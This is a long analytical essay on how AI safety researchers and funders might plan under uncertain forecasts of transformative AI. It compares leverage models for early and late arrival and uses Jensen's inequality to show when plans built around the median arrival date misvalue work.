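This works well for someone in 2026 planning for 2035, but less well for the next two years. In March Ord already thought it debatable whether AI had reached the cloud. Readers also objected that his examples of transformative AI could happen years apart. For example, AI might double the rate of technological progress well before it could take over the world or had made half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord accepted this but kept his loose definition.

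A planner can reduce some of the vagueness by using a different curve for each project, based on the event that would make that project no longer useful. A method for checking that AIs that do research are trustworthy has to be ready before companies hand their research over to them, which will probably happen in 2027 according to the November forecasts. A plan to support people who lose their jobs to AI has a later deadline.

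Wide distributions are also hard to explain. Ord imagines a clever policy-maker who studies Kokotajlo's forecast and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean between three and five. Some of his readers suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit.

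A more serious risk is that a minister hears "we don't know" and picks whichever date is most convenient. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compared this uncertainty to that facing a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it can't build defences in a year, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which it may well have time to finish.

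A distribution is hard to explain, so public statements about it need care, but that difficulty hardly justifies planning with less information. An organisation can use the whole distribution in its calculations and still give its staff a single deadline.

### One plan or many

The town can prepare both an evacuation plan and earthworks, but a research group of six people may not be able to prepare for 2027, 2035 and 2050 at once. Trying could spread the group too thinly to be useful at any of those dates. Ord's answer, as Wiblin reports it, is to specialise. Governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals don't need to cover them all. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive sooner.

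This is a good answer for individuals, but it relies on somebody knowing what everyone else is doing. Ord suspects that the safety community is betting too heavily on early arrival, but he isn't sure because the full portfolio is hard to see. A funder with a large share of the field's money can correct an imbalance, whereas a student choosing a career can do little more than guess whether one exists. Specialising can also break up work that needs several groups at once, such as OpenAI's 2023 plan to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

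But planning over the whole distribution doesn't always mean spreading effort, because the aim is the best average result, and sometimes a single project offers it. If one project would do more expected good per pound than any other, no matter how much money it received, a funder who had considered every date would still put everything into it. Spreading effort makes sense when each project's returns diminish as it grows, and how much to spread it depends on how quickly they diminish.

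Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs AI to arrive after 2027, or if it assumes arrival in 2027 and has no fallback. An organisation could avoid both faults without preparing fully for every date, by planning for 2027 while keeping enough money and staff to continue afterwards. The first fault is harder to avoid, since Zvi says he has yet to see a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. The most useful preparation for that year may be trying to delay superintelligence.

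## The case for giving early or late arrival extra weight

The survival curve shows how likely a project is to finish in time, but not how much difference it would make. A year of safety research might matter far more if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045, because few other people would have started to help by 2028. It might also matter less, because nobody would have time to use the results. This difference in leverage can justify giving a date more weight than its probability alone would.

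Each arrival date t gets a weight of p(t) × L(t), where p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at t and L(t) is the leverage of the work if it does. Suppose a planner thinks early arrival is 20% likely and late arrival 80% likely, but expects the work to have five times as much leverage if AI arrives early. The weights are 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late, so the planner should give early arrival 56% of their attention. If the work has only three times as much leverage, that share falls to 43%, though the probability of early arrival is still 20%.

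Leverage depends on the work and on who does it, so two people with the same forecast can reasonably use different weights. Planners can also easily penalise slow projects twice, by multiplying by the survival probability when their estimate of leverage already accounts for the chance that work finishes too late.

### Two models from 2015

The most explicit attempt to estimate these weights is more than ten years old. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared research that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years (by about 2035) with research that would help if it arrived in the five decades after that (by about 2085). He left out the possibility that no such AI would arrive by then, since current work would probably matter less in that case.

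Almost everyone in 2015 thought late arrival much more likely. Cotton-Barratt argued for taking early arrival seriously anyway because so few people could prepare for it. Many people would have a chance to work on AI risk before 2060, but only those already interested could do much before 2025. A year of one researcher's work is therefore a larger share of the total if AI comes early, which makes it more valuable when returns are diminishing.

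His first model covers the direct value of research. It assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, which he thought reasonable when nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. The slope of log x is 1/x, so if a problem will eventually receive ten times as much work, one more unit adds a tenth as much to the chance of success. The value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is then

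[p(early) / p(late)] × [n(early) / n(late)] × [r(late) / r(early)].

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total amount of work each problem will receive before the world needs a solution. The relevance term gives early arrival more weight if researchers can guess more accurately what AI will look like in ten years than in fifty.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

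That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. His second model goes to the opposite extreme. Past work attracts new work, so the total on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises it by 1% now keeps it 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total has become, so the date when the world needs a solution drops out of the calculation. What matters is how large an increase one more unit of work represents, which depends on h, the amount of work people have already done. The ratio becomes

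[p(early) / p(late)] × [h(late) / h(early)].

The median inputs give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this model late-focused work was about half again as valuable.

| Input | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early relative to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late relative to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
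| Work done so far, late relative to early | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

These estimates are few, all come from one institute, and differ widely. The first model makes early-focused work about an eighth as valuable as late-focused work with the lowest value of every input, and about 150 times as valuable with the highest. Perhaps nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt accepted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. He had designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

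His most robust conclusion was that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity to prepare for one case will often be worth more than a typical opportunity to prepare for the other. He also inferred that work on late arrival was useful mainly for attracting more people and attention, which supports capacity building.

The probabilities have changed a lot since then. If the other medians stay the same, the first model favours early-focused work when early arrival is more than a fifteenth as likely as late arrival, and the second when it is more than a third as likely. Kokotajlo's and Ord's 2026 forecasts both exceed the second threshold, while the later forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts probably does not. But the other inputs have changed too, and Cotton-Barratt's early period now has only about nine years left, so the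 models are more useful for their structure than for their results.

Cotton-Barratt also considered what people would do without a model. They like close, concrete problems, which might lead them to spend too much on early arrival. They also hate looking silly. If early arrival has a 1% chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will very probably seem to have wasted them. He thought the second effect was stronger. That was plausible in 2015, but Ord observed that the fear of looking silly can now discourage slow projects.

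### The recent case for early arrival

Ord's essay prompted a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who thought deferring to other experts would barely change his forecast. He gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years. He accepted that forecasts should span a wide range of dates, but still thought that most people, or at least most of the field's workforce after adjusting for quality, should focus on early arrival.

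Two of Greenblatt's reasons correspond to terms in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and research is easier to design for a world that has changed less. Greenblatt also briefly mentions that he expects people to think more clearly about a near, concrete situation than about a remote one.

He adds that early arrival is more dangerous, and that most kinds of work have more leverage when the danger is greater. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney makes a similar argument for people who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall. For them, most of the danger may come from unusually early arrival. The median arrival date among futures that end in catastrophe might fall at only the 20th percentile of the whole timeline distribution.

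Greater danger can raise or lower a project's leverage, depending on how bad the situation already is. Suppose a project raises the odds of a good outcome by the same small percentage whenever AI arrives. The gain in probability is then proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of a good outcome without the project. This is largest when q is 50%. If q is 50% for early arrival and 90% for late, the project has about 2.8 times as much leverage in the early case (0.25 versus 0.09). If q is 10% for early arrival and 50% for late, it has about 2.8 times as much leverage in the late case. Someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly ends badly therefore has a reason to work on late arrival instead. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his argument depends on his own view of the risk.

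He also expects most work designed for early arrival to remain useful if AI takes longer, and work designed for late arrival to be less useful if AI comes soon. This could substantially favor early-focused work. For example, if early and late arrival are equally likely and offer equal leverage, an early-focused project that keeps 60% of its value when AI is late would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. A late-focused project that keeps 20% of its value when AI is early would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

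The advantage would shrink if AI systems could finish research that people had only started. Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that developers could use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct the first AIs capable of alignment research. Without one, developers would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. On this view, it can make sense to work on ideas that human researchers would need decades to make practical.

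This is a good argument for some theoretical research, provided that developers assign AIs to it and can tell whether the results are sound. It is weaker for slow work that consists of building relationships and experience, such as a career in government, which an AI can't take over halfway through.

Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm. One reader objected that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify building frontier models, hoping to make them safer, and so speed up development. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, that could do more harm than good. Greenblatt had said that people working on early arrival should consider such harms, but thought they were usually small. That seems more plausible for research on monitoring AI than for starting a company that competes to build it.

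Focusing on early arrival is compatible with capacity building. In a separate comment, Greenblatt argued that funders were neglecting retreats and community building for people who care about the long-term future, partly because this work has lower status than it should.

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that work on making a future without an AI catastrophe as good as possible may have more leverage if AI comes late. He doubted that this work should be a large share of the field's effort, but he was very unsure.

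### How much the future is worth

A few months earlier, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill had examined that possibility in detail in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside the probability of each date and tried to estimate only its leverage.

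In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, progress then accelerates quickly, and governments have made few preparations. By 2035 China might lead, and institutions would have had almost a decade to get used to AI at roughly the level of early 2026. By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which would give people more warning and more time to use human-level AIs to help with safety.

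The authors distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future:

- **Preventing takeover:** the reduction in the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by the value of the future if it doesn't.
- **Improving the trajectory:** the increase in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point does more good if the future it protects is likely to go well. Arguments about leverage often leave this out and consider only how much people can reduce the risk. MacAskill and Taylor therefore estimated the chance of a near-best future for each scenario, assuming no takeover. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding the failures before it.

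| Probability (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
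| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both found that the future was worth most if AI arrived in 2035. It was worth 29% more than with arrival in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's, which they summarise as 30–50%. They roughly agree on this comparison even though Taylor thinks a near-best future is several times more likely than MacAskill does.

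The 2045 figure should be 0.157, not 0.14, because that is the product of Taylor's four probabilities for that year. On her inputs, the future is then worth about 75% more with arrival in 2035 than in 2045, instead of 93% more. The order of the scenarios stays the same.

Taylor's first row shows why the middle date has the lowest risk. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 22% if the United States dominates and 50% if China does, so the total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2035, the risk under American dominance falls to 10%, because slower progress and better preparation make a coup harder. By 2045 it is 7%, but China's chance of dominance has risen to 50%, which outweighs the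 improvement.

A reader may reasonably reject the 50% figure for concentration of power under Chinese dominance. Halving it would almost remove the gap between 2035 and 2045 in this row, though the other rows would still favour 2035. The authors say that many of their inputs are guesses, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

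By this estimate, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 has more leverage in the early case only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet this threshold. If AI arrives soon, the field will be short of people with the right knowledge, and there will be no time to train more.

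They expect money to have more leverage around 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. With more time, funders could expand their spending gradually, and might eventually pay for large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of the field, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

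Growth doesn't necessarily increase a funder's leverage, because governments and other donors would also have had longer to take an interest. Under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's first model, a donor whose money grew sixfold while total spending on the problem grew tenfold would have 0.6 times as much leverage as before. MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders therefore depends on useful opportunities growing quickly enough to absorb the extra money, which they expect but can't show.

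One tentative recommendation is that people trying to improve the trajectory focus on AI arriving as late as 2045. The chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher then, so their improvements are more likely to matter. It is less clear whether they could achieve larger improvements. Safety researchers now have close links to the leading American companies, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

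MacAskill and Taylor ignore probability, so a planner still has to multiply leverage by the probability of each arrival date. A funder who could reduce takeover risk equally in both cases would give 2035 up to about 1.5 times the leverage of 2027. If the funder thought arrival in 2027 was twice as likely as arrival around 2035, the early date would still deserve more weight. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues push some planners in that direction. But less can now be done to prepare for arrival in 2027. A two-year project has a much smaller chance of helping if it starts now than if it had started in January 2026, when the note appeared.

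### Slow projects and the field's current balance

Ord accepts much of the argument for giving early arrival extra weight. He told Wiblin that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. He gives late arrival extra weight because he thinks some kinds of work can grow much larger if they have time.

One of Ord's examples is AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should manage AI. When he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. A one-year project could not have produced that result. But Ord chose this example, like Giving What We Can, after it had succeeded.

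Ord thinks late arrival could also make new kinds of work possible, for example if national or international projects replace today's companies at the frontier. People who plan for late arrival should tailor less of their work to the leaders and companies of 2026. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took another decade to arrive. But Ord warns in his Forethought essay that people worried about AI risk may have lost influence by then because the changes they predicted hadn't happened.

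The current neglect of safety work can matter more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value despite that chance. If neglect makes direct work three times as valuable now as it will be later, the project has to do 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 times as much good as the direct work to be equally worthwhile. Ord believes the best slow projects can exceed that, but many ordinary ones probably can't.

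Some of the work for 2040 has to begin before anyone knows whether AI will take that long, because some things grow in proportion to their current size. If a community grows by 20% a year and starts three years late, it will be about 42% smaller at every later date than if it had started on time. A common reply is that people can do the urgent work now and leave the slow work until they know that AI will be late. Delaney considers it easier to switch from an early focus to a late one than the reverse. This is true for a researcher choosing topics, but less so for a community that takes years to grow.

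People also disagree about how the field divides its effort. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society prepare too little for early arrival, but he suspects the safety community focuses on it too heavily.

One reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment first, which means much of their work depends on having more time. The same reader had seen almost no research reports on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. Levin, a writer on the blog Multiplier, takes a third position and suspects that the current balance is close to what leverage would justify.

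The dispute is partly about which projects count as bets on early or late arrival. Someone with a median of 2038 would see a three-year alignment project as a bet on early arrival, while someone who expects the crisis in 2027 would see it as a bet on late arrival. There seems to be no public count of how much money or labour goes to each period, and a count would settle little unless both sides agreed on how to classify the projects.

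### A two-year degree under four methods

Career choices show how much these weights can change a decision. Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, considers someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year from graduation until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. Levin assumes the person achieves nothing during the degree and otherwise has the same effect every year.

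He starts with a median estimate of the end of 2033 for transformative AI. Going straight into work gives seven years before then. Taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, so the two options tie (5 × 1.4 = 7).

Using the whole distribution makes the degree slightly better than the job, because the years from 2034 to 2036 now count. Suppose the survival probability falls in a straight line from 100% at the start of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2033, and then to 40% at the end of 2036. If each year is weighted by this probability, the job is worth 6.60 years of work and the degree 6.64.

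Levin then replaces arrival dates with what he calls decision importance. People will make some of the most important decisions before transformative AI arrives and others afterwards, when they choose how to use it. He uses Greenblatt's figures, which put 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. These dates are later than Greenblatt's forecast for AI capabilities. The final 40% is the same for the job and the degree, so the comparison leaves it out. The job now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63. Levin calls this a more decisive win for the degree, though the margin is only 5%.

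In the last step, Levin accounts for leverage by multiplying the weight on the period before 2029 by three and the weight on the period after 2036 by a third, leaving the years between unchanged. This gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which he rescales to 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The job then scores 87, and the degree scores (24 + 19) × 1.4, or about 60. He writes that it is better "to show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose".

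| Method | Job now | Degree first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before the median | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Years weighted by survival probability (illustrative) | 6.60 | 6.64 | Degree, narrowly |
| Decision importance | 60 | 63 | Degree |
| Decision importance with leverage | 87 | 60 | Job |

The multipliers are rough, and Levin says they could be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Without the multipliers, the degree gains 0.4 × 45 = 18 points compared with the job after 2028 and loses 15 points before then. The job is better whenever the early multiplier is above 18 / 15 = 1.2, so the result doesn't depend on a multiplier as large as three. The multiplier for the period after 2036 makes no difference, because both options have the same value then.

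The assumption that a new employee is fully effective from the first day matters more. If the early multiplier is three, the job is the better choice only if the newcomer achieves at least 40% of a normal year's results in each of the first two years. Many entry-level employees probably do, but the case for the degree is stronger for someone whose first job would consist mostly of learning. It is also stronger for someone who wants to improve how a future without takeover goes, because that person's early multiplier could be below one if MacAskill and Taylor are right that this work has more leverage when AI comes late.

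## What Jensen's inequality shows about median-based plans

In Levin's example, the job and the degree tied at the median date, but the degree came out slightly ahead over the whole distribution. For most plans, the result at the median date likewise differs from the average result over all dates, and a planner needs to know which is higher. Ord told Wiblin that using point estimates without their error bars is one of the 14 mistakes he most often sees in thinking about timelines.

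Jensen's inequality helps to answer this, but it is easy to misapply. Planners may treat the median as if it were the mean, or assume that misjudging a plan's value means they chose the wrong plan.

### Two equally likely dates

Let T be the number of years until transformative AI arrives, and let f(T) be the value of a plan if AI arrives after T years. A planner can work out the value for each possible wait and average the results, or average the waits and work out the value once. If f is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

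E[f(T)] ≤ f(E[T]),

where E is the probability-weighted average. If f is convex, the inequality is reversed. If f is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 4 years or in 16, so the mean wait is 10 years. If a plan's value is the square root of T, the wait in years, its returns are concave. The plan is worth 2 if AI arrives in 4 years and 4 if it arrives in 16, for an average of 3, but it would be worth √10, or about 3.16, if AI were certain to arrive in 10 years. The average is lower because a wait six years shorter than the mean reduces the value by 1.16, while a wait six years longer adds only 0.84. If the plan's value is T² instead, its returns are convex, and the average is (16 + 256)/2 = 136, compared with 100 for a certain wait of 10 years.

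Anyone who plans to the mean date will overvalue concave plans and undervalue convex ones. This may not hold for the median, which planners usually choose. The example doesn't show the difference because the midpoint of two equally likely dates is the mean and, by convention, also the median.

If AI is equally likely to arrive in 4, 9 or 25 years, the median is 9 years and the mean is about 12.7. A plan whose value is the square root of the years until AI arrives would be worth 2, 3 or 5, which averages 3.33. This average is below the plan's value at the mean, 3.56, as Jensen's inequality requires for concave returns. But it is above the plan's value at the median, 3, so a planner who used the median would undervalue the plan even though its returns are concave.

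### What the value at the median measures

The value at the median is still meaningful. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) explains that if a function always rises or always falls, applying it to the median of a quantity gives the median of the results. So if a plan's value rises with time, f(9) is its median result, and the plan is as likely to do better than that as worse. The same doesn't hold for the average unless the function is a straight line.

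An average over possible arrival dates is meaningful for much safety research, even though AI will arrive only once, because the value being averaged is a probability. If f(T) is the chance that a research programme succeeds when it has T years, then E[f(T)] is the programme's overall chance of success. The value of f at the median T is the chance of success if AI arrives exactly at the median date.

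The difference between the two is limited, because the mean and the median of any quantity are at most one standard deviation apart. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) gives a short proof. The gap between the mean and the median is no larger than the average distance from the median, which is no larger than the average distance from the mean, because the median minimises average distance. The average distance from the mean is never more than the standard deviation. In the example with three dates, the plan's value has a standard deviation of about 1.25, and the error is 0.33. If a plan's value hardly changes with the arrival date, the median will therefore give nearly the right value.

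To find the direction of the error, it helps to split it into two parts. Write m for the median and μ for the mean. Then

E[f(T)] − f(m) = [f(μ) − f(m)] + [E[f(T)] − f(μ)].

The first bracket comes from skew and is positive if the mean is later than the median and the plan gains value with time. The second comes from curvature. Jensen's inequality covers only this bracket, so it is negative for concave returns and positive for convex ones. With the three dates, skew adds 0.56 and curvature subtracts 0.23.

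The gap between the expected return and the return at the median date has two parts. The first is the expected return minus the return at the mean date, and the second is the return at the mean date minus the return at the median date. If returns are convex and rise with time, both parts are positive in a right-skewed forecast, so the median always gives too low a value. If returns are concave and rise with time, the first part is negative and the second is positive, so whether the median gives too high or too low a value depends on which part is larger.

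This split requires a finite mean, which a forecast lacks if AI might never arrive. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* suggests averaging only over the futures in which AI does arrive. That works well for safety research that would have no use if AI never came, because a planner can value the work in those futures and then multiply by the chance that AI arrives. But the median has to come from the same futures. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, confusing this conditional median with the unconditional one would add an error of several years.

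### Three kinds of concave returns

A log-normal distribution is a simple model of a right-skewed forecast. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so AI is as likely to take more than twice the median wait as less than half of it. Suppose the median is 6 years and the log-spread, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait, is 1. The 10th percentile is 1.7 years and the 90th is 21.6. The mean is 6 × e^0.5, or about 9.9 years, and AI has a 69% chance of arriving sooner than that.

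The table shows what happens to three plans under this forecast. All three have concave returns.

| Value of the plan | At the median | Average over all dates | Part due to skew | Part due to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 1.79 | 1.79 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| √T | 2.45 | 2.78 | +0.70 | −0.37 |
| 1 − exp(−T/3) | 0.86 | 0.78 | +0.10 | −0.18 |

With logarithmic returns, the two parts cancel exactly, so the average return equals the return at the median. With square-root returns, the average is 13% higher.

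The last row describes a search for a solution that would take three years on average, with the same chance of success every month until someone finds it. If AI arrives at the median date, the search has an 86% chance of having succeeded, but averaged over all possible arrival dates, the chance is 78%. If AI arrives at the 10th percentile, the chance falls by 44 percentage points from its value at the median, to 43%. If AI arrives at the 90th percentile, it rises by only 13 points, because the search had very likely succeeded by the median date.

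A slower search reverses the error. If finding the solution would take 20 years on average, the chance of success is 26% at the median date and 32% overall. The returns are still concave, but late dates now raise the overall chance more than early dates lower it. The error disappears when the average search time is about seven years, slightly longer than the median wait.

Anyone who knows only that a project's returns are concave therefore can't tell whether the median overvalues or undervalues it.

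### Curvature against the logarithm of time

There is a better test for this forecast, and it also comes from Jensen's inequality. Let x = ln T, and let g(x) be the plan's value written in terms of x, so that g(x) = f(eˣ). Under the log-normal forecast, x has a symmetric distribution, and its mean and median are both ln m. Applying Jensen's inequality to g instead of f gives the following result when g is concave:

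E[f(T)] = E[g(x)] ≤ g(E[x]) = g(ln m) = f(m).

Using the logarithm of time removes the gap between the mean and the median, so the only remaining error comes from the curvature of g. The median gives too high a value when g is concave, too low a value when g is convex, and the right value when g is a straight line. A straight line in the logarithm of time is a logarithmic return, which is why the two parts of the error cancelled in the first row of the table.

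To apply the test, a planner can check whether each doubling of the available time adds more or less than the previous one. (In calculus terms, this means checking whether t × f′(t) rises or falls as t increases.) The table shows the gain from three successive doublings.

| Value of the plan | 3 to 6 years | 6 to 12 years | 12 to 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| √T | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
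| Search averaging 3 years | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Search averaging 20 years | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

For the square-root plan, the gains grow with every doubling, so planning around the median must undervalue it. The two searches are less clear-cut because, plotted against the logarithm of time, each curve bends upwards until the wait equals the average search time and downwards after that. AI has only a 24% chance of arriving within three years, so most of the forecast falls on the downward-bending part of the fast search's curve. It has an 89% chance of arriving within 20 years, so most of the forecast falls on the upward-bending part of the slow search's curve. This suggests the direction of each error but doesn't prove it, so the planner has to calculate the average for each search.

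The test works for any forecast that is symmetric in the logarithm of time, even if it is not log-normal. A planner can check a published forecast for this symmetry by comparing the ratio of the median wait to the 10th percentile with the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. If the two ratios are about equal, the test is a good guide.

Many forecasts fail this check. The Forethought essay puts Kokotajlo's early-2026 percentiles at 1, 4 and more than 25 years, so his median is 4 times the lower figure and the upper figure is more than 6 times his median. Ord's percentiles are 3, 12 and 100 years, with ratios of 4 and about 8. Both forecasts have a longer late tail even on a logarithmic scale, so the median undervalues logarithmic returns too. If each side of the forecast follows half a bell curve on that scale, fitted to these percentiles, the certain wait that gives the right value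 for logarithmic returns is about 4.6 years for Kokotajlo, compared with his median of 4, and about 15 for Ord, compared with 12.

Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder was more balanced. Its percentiles were about 5, 15 and 44 months from the month of publication, so both ratios were close to 3. Lifland's forecast in the same update had a far longer late tail, with ratios of about 4 and 13, so a rule that works for one forecaster may fail for another predicting the same milestone.

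### Valuing a plan and choosing one

A planner can value a plan correctly and still make the wrong decision about changing it. Suppose a team does one unit of work a year until AI arrives, and its chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done. If AI arrives after T years, the total is T, so under the log-normal forecast, using the median gives exactly the right value for the plan.

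If a funder pays for a little extra work today, logarithmic returns mean that each unit adds 1/T to the plan's value. At the median date, that is 1/6, or 0.167. Averaged over all dates, it is 0.275, about 1.65 times as much. This is why Cotton-Barratt says his formula needs the average of 1/resources. Using the median gives exactly the right value for the plan, but it undervalues the extra work enough to change the funder's decision.

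A funder can sometimes choose the best plan without knowing when AI will arrive. Suppose the funder is choosing how many researchers, n, the team should employ for the whole period. The total work is then n × T, and its logarithm is ln n + ln T. The arrival date affects how valuable the team is, but one more researcher adds about 1/n to the logarithm whether AI comes in two years or in forty, so even a large forecast error doesn't change the best choice of n. More generally, a funder can ignore timelines when every option gains or loses by the same factor as the date changes.

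What matters for a choice is therefore how marginal value depends on the arrival date. Let u(n, T) be the value of choosing an amount n of some activity when AI arrives after T years. If more of the activity has diminishing returns, a distribution-based plan increases n until its average marginal value, net of cost, is zero:

E[∂u/∂n] = 0.

A planner who relies on the median date increases an activity until its marginal value would be zero if that date were correct. The planner should do more of the activity if its marginal value at that level, averaged over the possible dates, is positive, and less if it is negative.

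*Increasing risk II* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1971) studies how people should change a decision when an uncertain quantity becomes more spread out but keeps the same mean. The answer depends on the curvature of marginal value rather than total value. People should choose more if marginal value is a convex function of the uncertain quantity, and less if it is concave.

Household saving is the standard example. Suppose a household will have either £10,000 or £30,000 to spend next year, with equal probability, and the value of spending rises with its logarithm. An extra pound is then worth either 1/10,000 or 1/30,000, which averages 1/15,000. If the household were sure to have £20,000, an extra pound would be worth 1/20,000. The uncertainty makes a saved pound a third more valuable, so the household has a reason to save more.

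If the value of spending were quadratic instead, the household would still dislike the uncertainty, but it would save no more than if its income were certain. Simon and Theil's factory could plan around average orders for the same reason.

In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, Kimball (1990) used the term prudence for the tendency to save more because of uncertainty. He showed that it has the same mathematical structure as risk aversion, but depends on how the value of an extra pound curves rather than how the total value of spending curves. A safety funder deciding how much to spend now needs to consider prudence.

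Rothschild and Stiglitz's condition compares forecasts with the same mean, so a planner who starts from the median has to adapt it. For a log-normal forecast, the planner again uses the curvature of marginal value against the logarithm of time. If each doubling of the wait raises the value of an extra unit by more than the previous doubling did, or lowers it by less, planning around the median undervalues that unit.

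The test also applies to marginal values that fall with time, such as 1/T. When the wait doubles from three years to six, 1/T falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and when it doubles again, 1/T falls to 1/12. The second drop is smaller than the first (0.083 compared with 0.167) even though it spans more years, so the curve bends upwards as it falls.

### Direct work and capacity building at the margin

Suppose a funder is choosing between direct work and capacity building. An extra unit of direct work done today is worth 1/T, as in the example of the team. The value of capacity building could grow in proportion to T². For instance, if a training programme produces the same number of researchers every year, the number working grows in proportion to T, and their total years of work grow in proportion to T².

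Suppose the funder has followed a median-based plan until an extra unit of either direct work or capacity building would be worth 10 if AI arrived in exactly six years. Averaged over the log-normal forecast, the unit of direct work is worth about 16.5 and the unit of capacity building about 74. The plan therefore spends too little on both relative to spending whose value doesn't depend on when AI arrives. It also spends too little on capacity building relative to direct work, because the extra unit of capacity building is worth about 4.5 times as much on average.

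Planning around the median can make people undervalue both work that does most of its good if AI arrives early and work that does most of its good if AI arrives late, because the median leaves out both tails of the distribution.

For a log-normal forecast with log-spread σ, the average of Tᵏ is e^(k²σ²/2) times its value at the median. Since k appears only as a square, the error is the same size whether the value rises or falls with time. The last column of the table gives the fixed wait at which an extra unit would have its correct average value.

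| Value of an extra unit | Average relative to the value at the median | Certain wait that gives the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T² | 7.4 times | 2.2 years |
| 1/T | 1.65 times | 3.6 years |
| √T | 1.13 times | 7.7 years |
| T | 1.65 times | 9.9 years |
| T² | 7.4 times | 16.3 years |

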